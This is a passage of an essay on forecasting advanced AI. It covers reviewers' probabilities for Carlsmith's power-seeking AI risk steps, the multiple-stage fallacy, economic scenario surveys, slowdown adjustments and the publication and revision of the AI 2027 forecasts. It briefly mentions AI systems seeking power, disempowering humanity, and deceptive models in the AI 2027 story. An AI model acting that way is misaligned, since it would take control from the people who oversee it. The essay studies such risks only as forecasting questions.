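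In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gave only the new total, so readers couldn't tell which steps had changed. Doubling the chance of disempowerment to 80% would be enough by itself to produce the increase.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers to estimate probabilities for the same six steps, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects their answers. Good Judgment later put the questions to 21 superforecasters. The table shows most of the results, in per cent.

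| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
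| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

These people are not a representative sample of any group, so their average means little. The common template is useful because it shows where two people disagree. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070 but thought large failures would almost certainly follow if the early steps came true. The engineer was confident that people could build the systems but expected early warnings to prevent large failures. News of rapid AI progress should therefore raise Wallace's estimate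 a lot and barely change the engineer's.

The template also shows why forecasters' totals differ. Lifland's estimate is nearly six times Carlsmith's, although they agree on timelines. Lifland assigns twice Carlsmith's probability to disempowerment and almost twice to alignment difficulty, and these two steps account for most of the gap.

The superforecasters gave the first three steps a combined probability of 42%, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. They then gave disempowerment only 5%. They already mostly believe that AI will be powerful and hard to control, so convincing them of this would change little. They doubt that the damage would escalate until people permanently lost control.

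Some of the disagreement is about values. Aschenbrenner gave the last step only 50%, partly because he thought AI systems that had taken over might have better values than humans do. A record of accurate forecasting doesn't help much in judging whether they would.

### Does multiplying steps make the answer too low?

Garfinkel was surprised that his answers multiplied to 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's probabilities for each step multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave directly, although multiplying medians doesn't generally give the correct overall median (section 2). In all three cases the product is lower than the direct estimate.

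Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had named this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 2%. When Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky identified three mistakes behind such estimates:

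- People don't revise the later probabilities enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so adding more steps can make anything look unlikely.

To see how much the first mistake can matter, suppose there are six steps towards a disaster, and governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each step has a 20% chance if they are competent and an 80% chance if they are not. Without knowing which they are, a forecaster would give each step a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, governments are probably incompetent, so the chance of the second step rises to 68%. By the fourth step, if the first three have happened, it is 79%. The correct probability of all six steps is about half of 0.8⁶, or 13%, which is about eight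 times as high.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, applied the objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between them. The extra steps lowered Soares's own estimate too, from 77% with three steps to 69% with six.

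Soares also objected that Carlsmith made catastrophe depend on a series of conditions, so that humanity survives if any one of them fails. Someone could just as well make survival depend on several conditions. In his illustration, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). These probabilities multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, which makes catastrophe 77.5% likely.

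Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly need all three, since people might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years or with a mediocre research culture. This is a strong reply to the example. He thought his own list did fairly well on the same test, because almost any story of AI takeover includes a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity. He accepted that some hidden factor, such as general incompetence or very fast AI progress, could link the steps, and said he was thinking of raising his estimate of the chance of disempowerment for this reason.

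He also argued that some outcomes do need many things to happen, and that a forecaster who makes a single overall estimate can overlook this. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics would work Yudkowsky had criticised, made a similar case. Friends had nearly persuaded Kaufman that cryonics would work until he broke the question into steps. He wanted more examples of how such estimates had turned out before anyone called the method a fallacy. So if multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a lower number than a person's first guess, the lower number may be more accurate.

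Carlsmith checked his result with a three-step version: 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for catastrophe given both. The product is also about 5%, but this is a weak check because he already knew the six-step answer and was trying to be consistent. A better test would randomly assign forecasters to give one, three or six probabilities for the same event. If the six-step group's overall probabilities were much lower, the format would be affecting the answer. Using events that resolve within a year would also show which format was most accurate.

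### Growth and jobs under three scenarios

Forecasters can also use conditional questions to compare alternative futures. If exactly one of several scenarios will happen, the overall forecast is the average of the forecasts for each, weighted by each scenario's probability.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used this design in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, participants forecast US economic outcomes both unconditionally and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's (section 2). The survey took eight hours on average. The final sample included 69 economists and 52 AI experts, out of 4,866 experts contacted, so participants may be unusually interested in the subject. The organisers weighted the economists' answers to correct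 for differences in experience and region.

On average, economists gave slow progress 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Group | Annual growth, 2045–49: overall | If progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050: overall | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
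| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists expected rapid progress to add one percentage point to growth, far below the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed. Many noted that electricity and computers took decades to show up in productivity figures. They were much less certain about the rapid scenario. Their combined distribution for 2050 gave at least a 10% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force, compared with 62% in early 2026.

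Even under slow AI progress, economists expected participation to fall to 59.2% by 2050, mainly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attributed the further fall to 55.0% under rapid progress to AI, and estimated that it amounts to roughly 10 million jobs. They warned that this is not a clean causal estimate, because worlds with slow and rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

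#### Checking whether the answers fit together

Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and gives growth a 50% chance of exceeding 5% if progress is rapid. Their overall chance of growth above 5% must then be at least 15%. If they also give growth above 4% only a 10% chance, they have contradicted themselves in a way that an ordinary survey would not reveal. The organisers ran similar checks and invited people to revise answers that failed. Even so, between 11% and 21% of the economists' fitted distributions, depending on the question, left no coherent forecast for the slow and moderate scenarios.

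#### What the economists disagreed about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by separating the variation in economists' forecasts into disagreement about how likely each scenario was and disagreement about the economic effects in each scenario. They found that most of the disagreement was about the effects.

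A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose growth will be 3.5% under rapid progress and 2.3% otherwise. An economist at the lower quartile gives rapid progress a 6.7% chance and so expects average growth of 2.4%, while one at the upper quartile gives it a 20% chance and expects 2.5%. Now suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one thinks it would bring growth of 3.5% and the other 10%. They expect average growth of 2.5% and 3.4%, a gap several times as large as that between the first two economists.

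The result is less conclusive for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may still disagree about how much AI improves over the following twenty years. The analysis counts that as disagreement about economic effects, although it is about AI progress.

### Adding a possible slowdown to a timeline

The AI Futures Project's dates leave out any major deliberate slowdown (section 1), so a reader who wants an overall forecast has to allow for one separately. Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (December 2026) does this using a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The panel estimated the chance that deliberate slowing, whether voluntary or required by government, would delay TED-AI by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. It put the chance of a delay of at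 least 12 months at 19%.

The forecasters disagreed most about long delays. Given a one-year delay, they put the chance of it reaching two years at between 17% and 80%. Multiplied by the panel's 19% chance of a one-year delay, these estimates imply a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay. Much of the disagreement was about how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and whether the two countries could make a deal.

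Oscar combined the forecasts in three steps:

1. He took each AI Futures Project author's distribution for TED-AI from August 2026 and shifted it to match their November update.
2. He turned the panel's four probabilities into a full distribution of delays, with a median of about 4 months and a mean of about 8.
3. He added a randomly drawn delay to each arrival date.

The median date for TED-AI moved back by 7 to 9 months. This is close to the mean delay, not the median delay, because a few long delays also push some dates past the middle of the distribution. For example, suppose arrival is equally likely in any of the next 120 months, and there is a 50% chance of a 16-month delay and a 50% chance of none. The median then moves back 8 months, from month 60 to month 68, which matches the mean delay.

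The calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely, and equally long, whether TED-AI would otherwise arrive early or late. This is doubtful, because a later arrival gives governments more time to pass laws, while an early one may frighten them into acting. Oscar expects the extra time to matter more, and the panellists who thought a government-mandated delay less likely did tend to expect AI sooner. If he is right, the combined forecast adds too much delay to the early dates and too little to the late ones. An agency preparing for an early arrival should therefore not count on the full 7 to 9 months of delay.

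A similar problem arises when someone uses the chance of a slowdown to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and a slowdown would halve the risk in either case.

| | Chance of a slowdown | Risk with a slowdown | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| AI is easy to control | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| Simple average | 20% | 11% | 22% |

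The averages in the bottom row give a total risk of 0.2 × 11% + 0.8 × 22%, or 19.8%. The correct total is lower, at 18.9%, because slowdowns happen more often where they are most needed. Applying this point to real forecasts, Oscar argues that alarming incidents are more likely when AI is dangerous and make a slowdown more likely, so a world with no slowdown is somewhat safer than it first appears.

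The same example shows how far a conditional forecast can differ from a causal one (section 5). In it, slowing down halves the risk, but a forecaster who answers correctly would give a 15.5% risk if there is a slowdown and 19.8% if there is not. A reader comparing the two might conclude that slowing down cuts the risk by only about a fifth.

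## Publishing a forecast alongside a written essay

When Carlsmith raised his estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI to more than 10% (section 7), he published the new number without his reasons. Essays about AI more often have the opposite fault of giving reasons but no number. Many forecasters who write for the public now publish both together.

### What each adds to the other

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives different reasons for different parts of his date range. AI could come late because makeshift notes turn out to be a poor substitute for lasting memory, or because a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 slows research more than he expects. His main reason for dates after 2045 is a leftover suspicion that he is fundamentally wrong about everything. A curve would show some probability after 2045 but not the reasons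 for it. Readers can use those reasons to update the forecast when news arrives. For example, a breakthrough in AI memory should make a memory-related delay less likely but hardly affect the probability that comes from his general suspicion.

A curve also can't show what would change the forecaster's mind. Kokotajlo wrote alongside his December 2025 forecast for the AI Futures Project that he would take AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and revenue only doubling as evidence for later ones.

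Numerical forecasts help readers locate disagreements. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect AI late and still predict high scores, because they think benchmarks reveal little about progress towards human-level AI. According to Epoch AI, this view of benchmarks is a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. Readers could easily miss it in two essays arguing for "sooner" and "later", but they can see it if both sides forecast the scores as well as the date.

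Writing down numbers also lets the forecaster and other people check and correct a forecast, which a prediction of "rapid progress in 2026" would not allow. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon, at a 50% success rate, that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by early March her forecast already felt much too conservative. A new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even at the slower long-run pace, 12 hours in February would become 35 to 40 hours by December.

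### Whether Karnofsky's numbers followed from his sources

Holden Karnofsky's three headline probabilities of 2021 (section 1) came in an essay that summarised nine in-depth pieces on AI timelines. In 2022, as part of an exercise in criticising influential arguments, a team of reviewers tested whether the headline numbers followed from those pieces. Only three of the nine gave probabilities by date. One of those three, on "semi-informative priors", largely ignores the details of current AI and bases its estimate on how long people have been trying to build advanced AI.

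| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 25% | 49% | 69% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 18% | about 56% | 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 18% |
| Karnofsky's headline | more than 10% | about 50% | about 67% |

(The 56% is a straight-line estimate between Cotra's 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.)

The reviewers fitted two kinds of curve to each source's figures for 2036 and 2100, and also combined the sources. They concluded that Karnofsky's forecast was consistent with the reports. The match is weaker for 2060, when the curves gave between 11% and 42% and Karnofsky gave about 50%. The fitting probably caused most of this gap. A curve fitted only to the 2036 and 2100 figures from Cotra's report gave about 40% by 2060, although Cotra's own median was 2050.

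A simpler test, which needs no curves, is to check what weights on the three sources would produce Karnofsky's figures. Equal weights would give 17% by 2036, 39% by 2060 and 56% by 2100, so he can't have weighted them equally if he used nothing else. If he gave the survey and Cotra's report the same weight as each other, the third report would need a weight of about 14% to match his figure for 2100 and about 6% to match his figure for 2060. Someone could therefore reach his numbers by mostly setting aside the third report, which is the most sceptical source.

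He may have had good reasons to do that. He was forecasting AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The reports used milestones at least as demanding, so their probabilities were, if anything, too low for his question. He mentioned this but thought it unimportant. However, he did not state his weights, and the reviewers recommended that he do so.

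The check could only show that the headline matched the reports, which were themselves uncertain. Cotra thought a probability anywhere from 2% to 45% by 2036 might be defensible. Six of the nine pieces also came from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run, as he disclosed.

Headline numbers can also spread without the essay's qualifications. According to the AI Futures Project's history of its members' forecasts, Lifland's view in 2021 roughly matched Karnofsky's three numbers. Anyone who treated the two forecasts as independent would probably have counted much of the same evidence twice.

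### Turning Anthropic's "powerful AI" into dated claims

Karnofsky's reviewers started with numbers. The company Anthropic supplied a date and a description. In March 2025 it told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Late that year an author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make the prediction checkable. The result, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, starts by listing what such a system should be able to do:

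- carry out all or nearly all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as human researchers would
- do nearly all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory in most relevant scientific fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies running to take over perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States

The author would consider the prediction clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these things by the start of July 2027. This is a lenient test, because a system that could do only one of the three would be enough to keep the prediction from being clearly false. The first item is the easiest to judge, but mainly for people who work at AI companies. If a company didn't release its best model, the public might have to wait to find out.

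Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not stated a probability. They sometimes used phrases like "we expect", which suggest more than 50%, and sometimes words like "could", which suggest perhaps 25%. The author settled on about 50% for Anthropic and gave 6% as a personal estimate.

If powerful AI arrives on time, a neutral observer should multiply the odds in favour of Anthropic's view by about eight, since the two forecasts for that outcome are 50% and 6%. If it doesn't, the relevant probabilities are 50% and 94%, and the odds should fall by only about half. Its failure to arrive on time would therefore be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's general outlook, and that evidence would come late.

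#### Working backwards to earlier dates

Amodei had earlier predicted that AI would write 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. The Redwood author thought this hadn't come true, but considered it a poor measure. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them only 20–40% faster at a time when it was probably writing most of the code they kept.

The author therefore worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, assuming fairly smooth progress, by compressing the *AI 2027* storyline into 60% of its original time.

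| Date | Speed-up for research engineers | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes one-day engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | – | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Does virtually all AI research and development |

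The author suggested halving METR's time horizons before comparing them with the task lengths, because real work inside a company is harder for AI than test tasks. The 12-hour estimate that surprised Cotra becomes 6 hours, a little short of the working day in the March row. Its interval becomes roughly 3 to 33 hours, so the March checkpoint couldn't distinguish between the two views. The June checkpoint could, because two weeks of work is about 80 hours, which requires a METR horizon of 160 hours, while the trend behind the author's scepticism reached only 16 hours by the end of 2026.

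The speed-up column is harder to use because the author named no measurement for it. Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026 implied that AI made coding four times as fast, ahead of the June row, but METR's study had found a factor of at most 1.2 (section 6). A believer and a sceptic could therefore each cite a result that supports their view.

Anthropic also never endorsed these checkpoints, so if it missed them, that would count against the Redwood author's reconstruction as well as the company. The author gave Anthropic some credit for making any prediction, and wished it had published intermediate predictions of its own.

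The exercise did reveal what the disagreement was about. The author's 6% relied on trends continuing, and the author named four ways in which progress could beat them:

- AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it automated engineering.
- Companies could find a much better way to scale up reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
- Time horizons could start growing much faster within their next two doublings.
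- Researchers could make a trend-breaking discovery, which the author thought happened about once a decade.

A reader who rejects the 6% can say which of the four they find more likely.

### Whether numbers lend guesses false authority

titotal thought the technical appendices made *AI 2027* look more rigorous than it was (section 6). Another critic worried about readers who would see page after page of figures, feel unable to argue with serious research and end up convinced, even though the document wasn't really written to persuade them. Lifland said he sympathised, having had the same worry about other people's models, and asked what further warnings would have helped.

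A vivid story makes this worse, because most people encounter the story first. A New York Times column, reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), opens with scenes set in 2027, in which Chinese spies have stolen America's AI secrets and engineers are alarmed by deceptive models. It explains only in the next paragraph that these scenes come from a forecasting group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that US Vice President JD Vance had read the story.

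Adding details to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. Lifland told AXRP that the authors wrote what they thought most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. He recalled giving the AI systems' particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. If a story contained five such details, each with a 20% chance given the others, all five would come true about once in 3,000 times. The broad outline could still be fairly likely, but a reader who finds the whole story convincing may not separate it from the details, and the appendix gives probability curves only for dates.

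#### The authors' case for publishing

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) admit in *AI 2027* that their task is impossible, and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They still think it is worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to play out a conflict over Taiwan. Writing out a whole future made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Concrete predictions, together with other people's stated disagreements, would also let everyone judge years later who had been right.

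Lifland defended the model separately in a forum debate in 2025. His argument had four steps:

1. It is important to forecast when AGI will arrive.
2. Any forecast that includes all the significant factors needs intuitive estimates for several important inputs.
3. Trying anyway, in public, improves general understanding and exposes the forecaster's reasoning better than a vague justification would.
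4. So publishing such models is good and important.

One critic rejected the idea that intuition can supply such precise inputs, arguing that forecasters' intuitions become reliable through feedback and nobody has had feedback on the arrival of AGI. In the critic's view, an honest forecaster would give a range of probabilities, such as "between 5% and 40%", and decline to name a median. Another participant replied that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unfamiliar events. The critic answered that this record shows only that people can forecast some kinds of events with some precision, and that it is unclear how far this ability extends to AGI.

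Publishing several people's curves makes readers less likely to think that the model has settled the matter. For example, in August 2026 the three forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the chance of the Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 at about 50%, about 60% and almost 90%.

The third step of Lifland's argument can be tested by checking whether the model exposed the reasoning behind the forecast. It did for people who ran the code. They found the errors described in section 6, which nobody could have found in an unexplained hunch. The reasoning was harder to see for everyone else. A critic who had rerun the model complained that two assumptions about accelerating progress almost entirely determined the date, and that the summary omitted one of them, the superexponential trend in time horizons. The authors had published that assumption, but Lifland accepted that they could have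 highlighted it more.

Lifland also guessed that a more rigorous model would have taken much longer and reached similar conclusions about how plausible AGI by 2027 was. The team's next model is evidence against the second part of that guess. With Lifland's inputs, it gave a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old time-horizon model's median date, compared with 50% in the old model.

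These tests don't undermine the case for publishing, since the forecast would otherwise rest on the same guesses, with no way to find the mistakes. But making a model available isn't enough to explain a forecast. Alongside the headline number, authors should name the one or two assumptions that determine it and show what it would be without them.

### How the AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts

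The project has since adopted several habits that make its forecasts easier to check.

It releases a working model, so readers can test an assumption without asking anyone. It also publishes a separate curve for each forecaster. In August 2026 these were the forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming no deliberate slowdown:

| Forecaster | 10% | Median | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
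| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The 10% dates are within five months of one another, while the 90% dates are up to forty years apart. A single team forecast would have hidden that the three forecasters largely agree about the risk of a very early date but disagree about how late it could be.

Each forecaster also keeps the model's output apart from the all-things-considered forecast and explains the difference.

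| Forecast | Model | Final view | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025: superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder | 43% | 60% | The model leaves out the automation of chip research and production |
| Halstead, August 2026: Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% | Unknown problems |
| Halstead, August 2026: Automated Coder by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% | Unknown problems |
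| Kokotajlo, August 2026: median for the Automated Coder | December 2027 | November 2027 | Progress compared with the *AI 2027* story |

The adjustments can go in opposite directions. In January 2026 Lifland put the Automated Coder about 1.5 years later than the model's date, and TED-AI 1.5 years earlier. He thought the model was too fast in reaching the Automated Coder and too slow from there to TED-AI, but a reader who saw only his final dates might think he considered it roughly right.

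Recording both numbers also lets a forecaster learn from the adjustments. In April 2025 Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, and the model's was December 2028. By the end of that year he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He still adjusted the new model's forecasts towards later dates, but by less, because it had gone through more testing.

The project dates each forecast and keeps the old ones on its website, where readers can overlay them on the new ones. The team also notes what has changed, including small corrections. For example, on 8 January 2026 it fixed a chart in its December post and noted that this moved one set of dates slightly later. Without such notes, a reader who compared two copies of the post might think the team had changed its views when it had only corrected a chart.

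### How the press misread *AI 2027*

Readers misunderstood the forecast despite its careful publication. The story was set in the authors' most likely year, but their medians for AGI were later (section 1), and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, was even subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword explaining the difference between their modal year and their medians.

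The new model came out on 30 December with later dates, and several newspapers reported a retreat. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) described Kokotajlo and his collaborators as "backpedaling" and reported him as saying that 2027 had been only "a central estimate" at the time of publication. In November, however, he had written that the authors' timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". The article therefore reported him as having expected AGI around 2027, when he had said he expected it later.

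On 27 January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a clarification that sorted the press errors into three kinds:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident that a milestone would arrive in 2027.
- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old most likely year with a different kind of number from the new model. The new number came from a single run with every input at its median, which can differ from the median of many simulations.
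- The same four papers implied that the date on the model's website was Kokotajlo's view. The site was using Lifland's inputs, which gave later dates.

The size of the apparent delay depends heavily on which numbers a reader compares.

| Comparison | Earlier date | Later date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story's year and eWeek's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | About 7 years |
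| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |

The newspapers correctly reported that both men had moved their forecasts to later dates, but exaggerated the change and missed its main cause, the improvements to the model (section 6).

The authors are partly to blame. They conceded that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently, and they changed the website to use Kokotajlo's inputs by default. A title with a year in it was also bound to look like a prediction for that year. Lifland has defended the choice, saying that it is fair to set a story in the most likely year if that year falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. The first condition was met, but the second was met only for people who read beyond the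 title.

Corrections after publication achieved little. In comments on the clarification, the AI Futures Project said it had written to each publication's contact address. Only one replied, and it denied that anything was wrong.

Summarizing the forecast by US presidential term might have helped, because a newspaper could print the probabilities in one sentence and few readers would mistake them for a date. Kokotajlo's early 2026 curve for TED-AI peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. It gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later ones.

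#### A history made from different questions

The clarification also listed the two men's medians since 2018. Kokotajlo had brought his median forward by about forty years before he pushed it back by less than four, so the "retreat" was small by comparison. But the listed medians are answers to several different questions.

| Date | Median | What Kokotajlo had forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|
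| 2018 | About 2070 | 30% by 2040 for human–machine parity |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | 40% by 2040 for HLMI |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A "point of no return" |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs |
| April 2025 | 2028 | An intelligence explosion |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI |

The first two medians are guesses from a single probability, according to the clarification. The twenty-year jump during 2020 also coincides with a change of milestone, and a point of no return could come well before AI outdoes the best human experts. Kokotajlo did come to expect advanced AI much sooner, but these records don't show exactly how much his expectations changed. His later forecasts avoid the problem by using fixed, named milestones.

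### Revisions from December 2025 to August 2026

The project tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. Its medians for the Automated Coder moved earlier twice in eight months.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

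In December Kokotajlo had kept the model's median but widened the curve in both directions, with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050. He had also written that private information pushed him towards earlier dates, and that he expected to move that way in one to three months. This is odd, because a forecaster who expects new evidence to raise a probability should already have raised it. For example, suppose he gave AGI by 2030 a probability of 50%, but saw a 70% chance that he would soon raise it to 60% and a 30% chance that he would leave it unchanged. His probability should already have been 57%, the weighted average of the two.

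#### April 2026

The AI Futures Project gave four main reasons for the April change:

1. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements.
2. The team added results for three new models: Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
3. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one.

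The first three reasons overlap, since the team shortened the doubling time in large part because of the new measurements and the new models. So the list contains roughly two pieces of evidence: a faster measured trend and one forecaster's impression of one model.

The simple formula in section 6 shows roughly how much each change contributed. With the 3-hour starting horizon used there, the milestone is 60 months away under a three-year requirement and a 5.5-month doubling time, and 38 months away under Kokotajlo's new values. The faster doubling time accounts for 14 to 16 months of the 22-month difference, depending on which input changes first, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. The full model is more complicated, but a reader who was less impressed by Opus 4.6 could restore the three-year requirement and keep most of the revision.

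The team also mentioned evidence from outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (section 10) that AI progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the story. Some researchers at AI companies were still predicting automated AI research even sooner than the team did. The team gave these predictions little weight, but argued that they must count for something, because if no researchers had held such views, that would have been a good reason to doubt the early dates.

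The revision also followed a rule that Kokotajlo had published in advance. In December he thought that benchmark trends would probably slow down within a year or two, and said he would move his forecast to earlier dates if they continued or accelerated. The trends continued, so he moved it earlier. Following the rule is better evidence of good practice than the new date is, because a forecaster who states a rule in advance has less room to reinterpret the news.

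#### August 2026

The August change differed in that the forecasts moved partly because the team changed its method. It replaced time horizons with coding uplift as its main guide to the Automated Coder and also used revenue (section 6). The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described the result as slightly shorter timelines with somewhat more confidence. Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's date, and Lifland again moved his later, for the same reasons as in December (section 1).

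The team also clarified what it was forecasting. Its supporting documents had implied that the dates allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed no such delays. When the team settled on assuming no slowdown (section 1), it edited the older documents to match. Without the change note, readers of the edited documents would not know that the earlier forecasts had been less clear. Because of the clarification, part of the movement between April and August could come from forecasters answering a slightly different question.

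The new condition, that governments and companies don't slow AI down, makes the forecasts harder to judge later. Suppose no Automated Coder exists in April 2030. Kokotajlo gave that outcome a 10% chance and Lifland gave it nearly 50%, so observing it should multiply the odds of Lifland's view over Kokotajlo's by almost five. But if there has been a slowdown by then, Kokotajlo can fairly reply that his condition failed. The forecasters could reduce this problem by defining a slowdown now and adding unconditional forecasts (section 2).

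The August dates lasted less than three months. In November the team moved all its medians for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explained that the team did so after estimating how much AI was already speeding up AI progress. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given that speedup less than a 4% chance (section 10).

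## Comparing published models with surveys of AI researchers

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected AI to take over AI research during 2027. The ESPAI's best-known date for human-level machines is 2047. Other forecasts published in 2026 fall between these dates or after 2047. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that his guest Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, has a median date of 2040 for full automation.

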